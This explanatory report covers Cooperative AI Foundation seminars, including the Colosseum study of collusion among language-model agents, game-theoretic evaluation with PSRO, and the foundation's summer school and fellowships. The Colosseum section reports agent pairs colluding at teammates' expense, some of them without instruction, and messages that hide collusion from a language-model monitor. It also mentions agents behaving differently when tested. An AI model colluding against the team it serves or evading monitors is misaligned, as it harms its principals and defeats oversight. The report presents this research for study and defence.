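Sahar Abdelnabi's April 2026 seminar was about Colosseum, a method for detecting collusion among agents that are supposed to be working together. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set teams of agents tasks such as scheduling meetings, sharing out software jobs and transferring hospital patients. Because the researchers can work out the best result for the whole team, they can measure how far a team falls short of it and whether some members did well at the others' expense. A separate language model reads the agents' messages and scores them for signs of collusion.

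In the main experiment, two members of a team could also talk privately. The researchers compared each team with one that had only a public channel. The pair gained an advantage over its teammates in 11 of 19 models without any instruction to collude, and in 15 when the researchers told it to pursue its own joint interest.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts any increase above zero. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show an increase by chance. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers say they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. The result for pairs told to collude is clearer.

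The experiment also shows why reading messages isn't enough to detect collusion. In the teams without such instructions, the pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models, but the messages looked markedly more collusive in only 2. Some agents planned in writing to collude, then chose ordinary actions. Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies, auditing private messages and checking agents' claims before others act on them, and both significantly reduced collusion. However, their method assumes that the auditor already knows which agents might be working together.

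### A score depends on who else is playing

Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan lectured in Marlow in 2025 on a problem that affects all these experiments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, an agent's environment includes the other agents, which adapt to it and to each other. An agent's score therefore depends partly on which agents it is tested against.

In Curvo and colleagues' work on GovSim, groups of five DeepSeek-V3 agents and groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents all survived the full year. A difference between the two models appeared when the researchers replaced one agent in each group with GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes. The DeepSeek groups still survived every time, but the GPT-4-turbo groups collapsed after an average of 3.7 months.

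Wellman recommends using a meta-game, a table that treats each whole strategy as a single move. Suppose two fleets play the fishing game from the first section for ten months, each using one of three programs. Restrained always holds back, and Greedy always overfishes. Copier holds back in the first month, then copies what the other fleet did the month before. Each cell shows the total for the program on the left.

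| | Against Restrained | Against Greedy | Against Copier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| **Greedy** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.7 |
| **Copier** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |

Greedy has the best average. But if nobody uses Restrained any more, the averages against Copier and Greedy are 19.5 for Copier, 15 for Restrained and 12 for Greedy, so Greedy falls from first place to last although its code hasn't changed.

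The table can also show which programs the fleets' owners would stick with. If both use Greedy, neither gains by switching to another program in the table. The same is true if both use Copier, and both owners do much better than with Greedy. But the table includes only programs that somebody thought of, and in either case an owner could gain by switching to one that is missing.

Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method that Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind and colleagues published in 2017, searches for the missing programs. Lanctot presented it in Toronto in 2026. It works as follows:

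1. Start with one or a few strategies and play them against each other to fill in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the table, which gives each strategy a probability.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as it can against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new agent to the table and go back to step 2. Stop when training no longer finds anything better.

Suppose the search starts with Copier alone. Two Copiers get 30 each. The best reply to Copier is to behave like it for nine months and overfish in the tenth, when Copier can no longer retaliate. This earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The new program earns more than Copier against both programs now in the table (32 to 30 against Copier, and 28 to 27 against the new program), so the equilibrium gives it all the weight.

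The next round of training finds a program that overfishes in the last two months. It gets 30 against the previous winner, which would get only 28 against itself. Each round moves the start of overfishing a month earlier. After ten additions, the search reaches a program that always overfishes. No program does better against it, and both fleets end up with 10.

The search found a weakness in Copier that didn't show up in the three-program table, but it also led to a bad outcome for both fleets. In a two-player game of pure competition, such as poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, but this isn't true in mixed-motive settings. PSRO can use other rules in step 2, so researchers don't have to accept the first equilibrium they find.

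The result also depends on both fleets knowing when the game ends. If there were always at least a two-in-three chance of another month, no program could do better against Copier than Copier itself does.

Actual language models don't necessarily follow this logic to the end. In the runs that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o and o3 took little as king until the final round, then took a large share. This resembles the first program the search found, but the betrayal didn't spread to earlier rounds. The result fits Lanctot's argument, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, that research should move beyond perfectly rational adversaries and study how agents adapt and model one another. Lanctot also presented Game of Thoughts, which likewise aims to improve results in complex strategic interactions. He concluded that safe systems will need to model how the agents they meet think and change.

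### From games to deployed systems

Small changes in presentation can make a large difference to these results, which is one reason for caution about applying them to real systems. Curvo and colleagues turned GovSim's fishery into a shared house where the agents have to clear away rubbish. Most of the models that had failed at fishing succeeded in the house, although the mathematics was equivalent. Rehm put the same law for expelling an agent to a vote in two forms. It got 8 per cent of votes when a preview named the agent who would have to go, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later round.

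Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real shared resources are far more complicated than theirs, with changing growth rates and users with different interests. They argue that simple scenarios make cooperation easier to study systematically, and that these were already hard for the models of the time. That is a good reason to use GovSim to compare conditions, such as groups with and without discussion, but a survival rate of 53 per cent in the simulation doesn't predict how often agents would sustain a real fishery.

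Deployed agents will also differ from each other more than the agents in most of these experiments. Nakamura and colleagues mainly used teams of copies of one model, and their tasks leave out memory and delayed consequences. Models may behave differently when they detect they are being tested. The researchers tried to make this less likely with realistic, interactive tasks, but did not measure it directly.

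At least one case comes from outside the laboratory. Nakamura and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how agents behaved and collaborated in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hammond and colleagues had already called for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

### Agents that are cooperative by design

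Tan Zhi-Xuan of the National University of Singapore proposes building cooperation into agents from the start, instead of training them first and then testing how they behave. Tan presented this approach, called "rational cooperative AI", in a January 2026 seminar and again in Toronto. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract, such an agent reasons explicitly about which goals or constraints people intend. For example, if it sees someone carrying plates to a table, it might infer that they are preparing a meal and fetch the cutlery. Tan argues that this approach avoids the uneven and unreliable behaviour of current generative AI and could be much more efficient in some applications.

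An explicit model of what an agent is trying to do should also be easier to inspect than a habit learned in training. But the agent can infer the wrong goal, and even a correct inference may not be enough for agents to coordinate. The two agents that kept reaching for the same ball shared a goal and still got in each other's way.

A cooperative agent may also meet uncooperative ones. In the ten-month fishing game, Restrained is as cooperative as a program can be, and it gets nothing against Greedy. Tan's proposal therefore includes institutions as well as agents, and the seminar covered automated negotiation and market intermediaries. Tan expects these to make some social dilemmas much easier to solve, but warns that people could lose things they care about unless the designers start from a fuller picture of what people value and how they reason.

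## How the summer school trains early-career researchers

### Who gets a place

The summer school began as an introduction to the field. In 2023 anyone over 18 could apply, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expected only a basic knowledge of AI and the mathematics behind it. Most participants in 2024 had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon. In its *Summer School 2025* announcement, the foundation still offered students and young professionals "a firm grounding" in cooperative AI, and mentioned sociology and economics among the disciplines it had in mind.

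In its *Summer School 2026* announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation called the school "an advanced programme" for people already working in or studying cooperative AI, with more emphasis on practical projects than before. It recommended its online course to people who had not yet written anything on the subject.

Admission became more demanding too. The form for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, had space for a CV and for short answers on why applicants were interested and what they saw as the field's most important challenges. In 2025 the foundation judged applications on five criteria:

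- potential for impact
- motivation and engagement with cooperative AI
- whether the school came at the right point in the applicant's career
- how the applicant prioritised the field's challenges
- what the applicant would contribute to the group

The 2024 web page has the same list, next to a remark about the many applications of "the past two years". Only one school had taken place by then, so the foundation may have added the list later. But the 2024 form did cover at least two of the five criteria.

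For 2026, applicants first had to send a piece of written work from the previous two years. It could be a published paper, course essay, research proposal or substantial blog post, as long as AI hadn't written most of it. The foundation then invited some of them to apply in full, and could offer a place straight away in exceptional cases. People who had done well in the online course could ask for an invitation without sending written work. A writing sample is probably better evidence of ability than a 200-word statement, but it favours people who have had the time and supervision to produce one.

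Students and independent researchers paid £249 in 2023 and £275 in 2026, and other professionals paid about twice as much. In Santa Cruz, the two fees were $350 and $700. The fee covers a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and the first dinner. The foundation can waive it for people whose university or employer can't pay, and asks them for a letter of support from a supervisor or equivalent. Since 2025 it has also advertised bursaries for costs such as travel, visas and food.

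Fees pay for very little of the summer school. In its 2024 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported £7,038 of income from events and £249,931 of spending on them. If all 46 participants had paid the student rate, the fees alone would have come to roughly £12,700, so many seem to have attended free.

### Posters, projects and advice

At the 2025 summer school in Marlow, each speaker held informal group office hours, and participants had time for one-to-one meetings. Participants presented their own research on posters and in short "lightning" talks. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, everyone also joined a team that designed a response to a set challenge. One challenge was to evaluate the properties that affect how AI agents cooperate. Cecilia Tilli's lecture there divided these properties into capabilities (what an agent can do) and dispositions (what it tends to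 do).

*Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025) describes how one team proposed to measure truthfulness by looking at what agents leave out. An agent selling a used car, for example, could answer every question truthfully and never mention that the brakes are worn. A test that only checked whether its statements were true would miss this. But agents can also leave things out by accident or for safety reasons, so an evaluator would have to notice the omission and work out the reason for it.

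Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral researcher, also presented a poster on "cooperative resilience", roughly how well a group of agents keeps working together when something disrupts it. Chacon-Chamorro had already written a paper on the first half of the research on the poster. The account describes the people at the school warmly, many of whom worked on closely related questions, and mentions new collaborations. But it dates from two days after the school ended, too early to know whether any of them lasted.

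Another participant had a degree in mathematics, statistics and economics with an actuarial specialisation. This person's CV page, *Education*, lists a project at the school on measuring how exploitable agents are in multi-agent systems.

In Toronto in 2026, teams spent the second half of the week on project work. Each team wrote a proposal for a project, which could be theoretical, experimental, about policy, or a tool for other researchers. Tilli first led a workshop on theories of change. A theory of change sets out each step between a piece of work and the good it should do, so that people can look for the weakest step. A team planning a test for collusion might write that the test will detect collusion, that AI companies will use the test, and that they will fix any systems that fail. The plan could break down at the second step if companies have no reason to run the test, however well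 it works.

Later in the week, Lewis Hammond gave a session on research methods, and the teams put their ideas through a red-teaming exercise, in which people look for weaknesses in a plan. One team proposed to study how AI systems with secret loyalties might behave among other agents. Another wanted to know how well language models that vote on people's behalf can work out what those people would want.

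Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won the prize for best project. They proposed to study bargaining between two players who meet only once and lack some relevant information. They asked whether changing what the players know could produce a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off however they would have played.

A simple sale shows why this is difficult. Suppose a seller has no use for a painting and names a single price for it. The buyer values it at either £40 or £100, with equal probability, and will pay any price up to that value. Only the buyer knows which. A price of £40 always leads to a sale. A price of £100 leads to a sale half the time, for an average of £50, so a seller who wants the highest average asks £100, and there is no sale if the buyer values the painting at £40.

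If the seller could see the buyer's valuation, they would set the price to match it. The seller would then make £70 on average and the buyer would still gain nothing, so the change would be a Pareto improvement. But a more cautious seller would have asked £40 from the start, and a buyer with the higher valuation would then have been £60 better off without the change. It is not a safe Pareto improvement, because it relies on an assumption about how the seller would have played.

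According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's recap, the winning team was especially good at combining ideas from the whole week. These included theories of change, the risk that research backfires, and a rule of thumb for choosing problems by how important they are, how few people work on them and how much difference extra work would make.

### The online course, fellowships and grants

Beginners now usually start with the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, an eight-week online course that takes about five hours a week. It covers subjects from game theory to backfire risks and includes a weekly discussion group led by someone who works in the field. The foundation expects little prior knowledge, and past participants have included a software engineer and a freelance journalist. The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August, ending three weeks after the Toronto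 school.

The PhD fellowships offer much more support to far fewer people. The call for the first round, *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees. The foundation chose 16 fellows, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits. Its accounts report 150 applications, whereas its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) reports 177. The second figure seems more likely because it fits the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), which reports a 35 per cent increase to 240 applications in the next round.

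The second round selected 14 fellows. They have budgets for conferences and computing, and the highest-ranked also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Applications for the next round close on 20 December 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* page.

Research grants were even harder to get in 2024, when the foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, totalling £657,000. It planned a separate track for early-career researchers from 2025. It also pays for places on other organisations' programmes, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. In early 2026 it helped fund a three-month fellowship in Cape Town, which accepted about one applicant in a hundred. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*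 lists Vincent Conitzer, Zhijing Jin and Joel Leibo among the mentors. All three have lectured at the summer school.

Some early-career researchers have taken part in more than one of these programmes. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys studied whether AI agents can represent people faithfully in a debate while in Cape Town, then won an honourable mention in Toronto for a poster on delegating deliberation to AI. Claude Formanek, a PhD fellow, was a research manager in Cape Town and won the best poster prize in Toronto.

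### Does the school help?

This overlap makes it hard to credit the school with its participants' success. Sauerberg and Formanek had been PhD fellows since January 2025, and both gave seminars for the foundation in spring 2026, months before they went to Toronto. Apinis and Agrawal had become fellows that February. So the foundation was already supporting three of the four members of the winning team when they arrived, as well as the poster prize winner and both runners-up. The school may well have helped them form a team and improve their ideas, but it can't have started their careers in the field.

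Rachel Freedman took part in the 2024 summer school before becoming one of the fellows announced in January 2025, but did so as a lecturer already working in the field. Niklas Lauffer, another fellow from the first round, was about to join Google DeepMind as a research scientist when the Cooperative AI Foundation published an interview with Lauffer in July 2026. In it, Lauffer said the community was the best part of the fellowship and didn't mention the summer school.

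The main direct evidence is a survey of the 2024 participants, in which 74 per cent of attendees said the school had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). This is a good result, since a dull or badly run school would probably have done worse.

It is much weaker evidence that the school changes careers. Neither Tilli's article nor the accounts give the number of people who answered. If all 46 did, 74 per cent means 34 people. But if only 23 answered, it means 17, and the share of the whole school who felt more motivated could be anywhere from 37 per cent, if none of the others did, to 87 per cent, if all of them did. People who enjoyed an event may also be more likely to fill in a form about it.

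Even a complete survey would have no comparison group. People who apply to a summer school on cooperative AI are already interested in it, and some would have become more interested anyway over the same months by reading, starting a PhD or taking the online course. Participants may also answer generously because the hosts paid for their hotel. The survey could also understate the school's effect, because someone who arrived fully committed could report no increase in motivation and still have learned a lot. To build a career in the field, participants also need a supervisor, money and a job.

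The foundation has had many more applicants than places, so it could get better evidence of the school's effect by comparing those who just got in with those who just missed out. It could check how many in each group were working in the field a few years later. It could also draw lots among candidates it can't otherwise separate. Because the numbers would be small, the foundation would need to combine several years. If 12 out of 20 people who attended stayed in the field, compared with 8 out of 20 who didn't attend, the difference could easily be chance.

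The school's cost per person is also unclear. The foundation spent £249,931 on events in 2024, up from £148,313 in 2023, but that total included other events, such as a retreat for 38 senior researchers in Santa Cruz. Dividing the whole sum by the school's 46 participants gives about £5,400 each, so the direct cost per person, excluding staff time, must have been lower. A fully funded PhD fellow costs several times as much every year, so the school could be worth its cost even if it made a lasting difference to only a few people.

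The foundation replies that most of its work takes years to have measurable effects. The trustees wrote in the 2024 accounts that they were therefore mainly assessing whether activities had gone well in the short term. Tilli made the same point about the foundation's first impact report, which covers work up to the end of 2024. This approach was reasonable in March 2025, when the second group of participants had been home for only nine months.

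It is less convincing now. The trustees said the first impact report would begin tracking results from year to year, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of blog posts up to September 2026 has no second report. The latest accounts in the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* are also for 2024. The first participants left London in July 2023, and some of those who were about to start a PhD should be close to finishing it. The foundation could ask them what they are working on.
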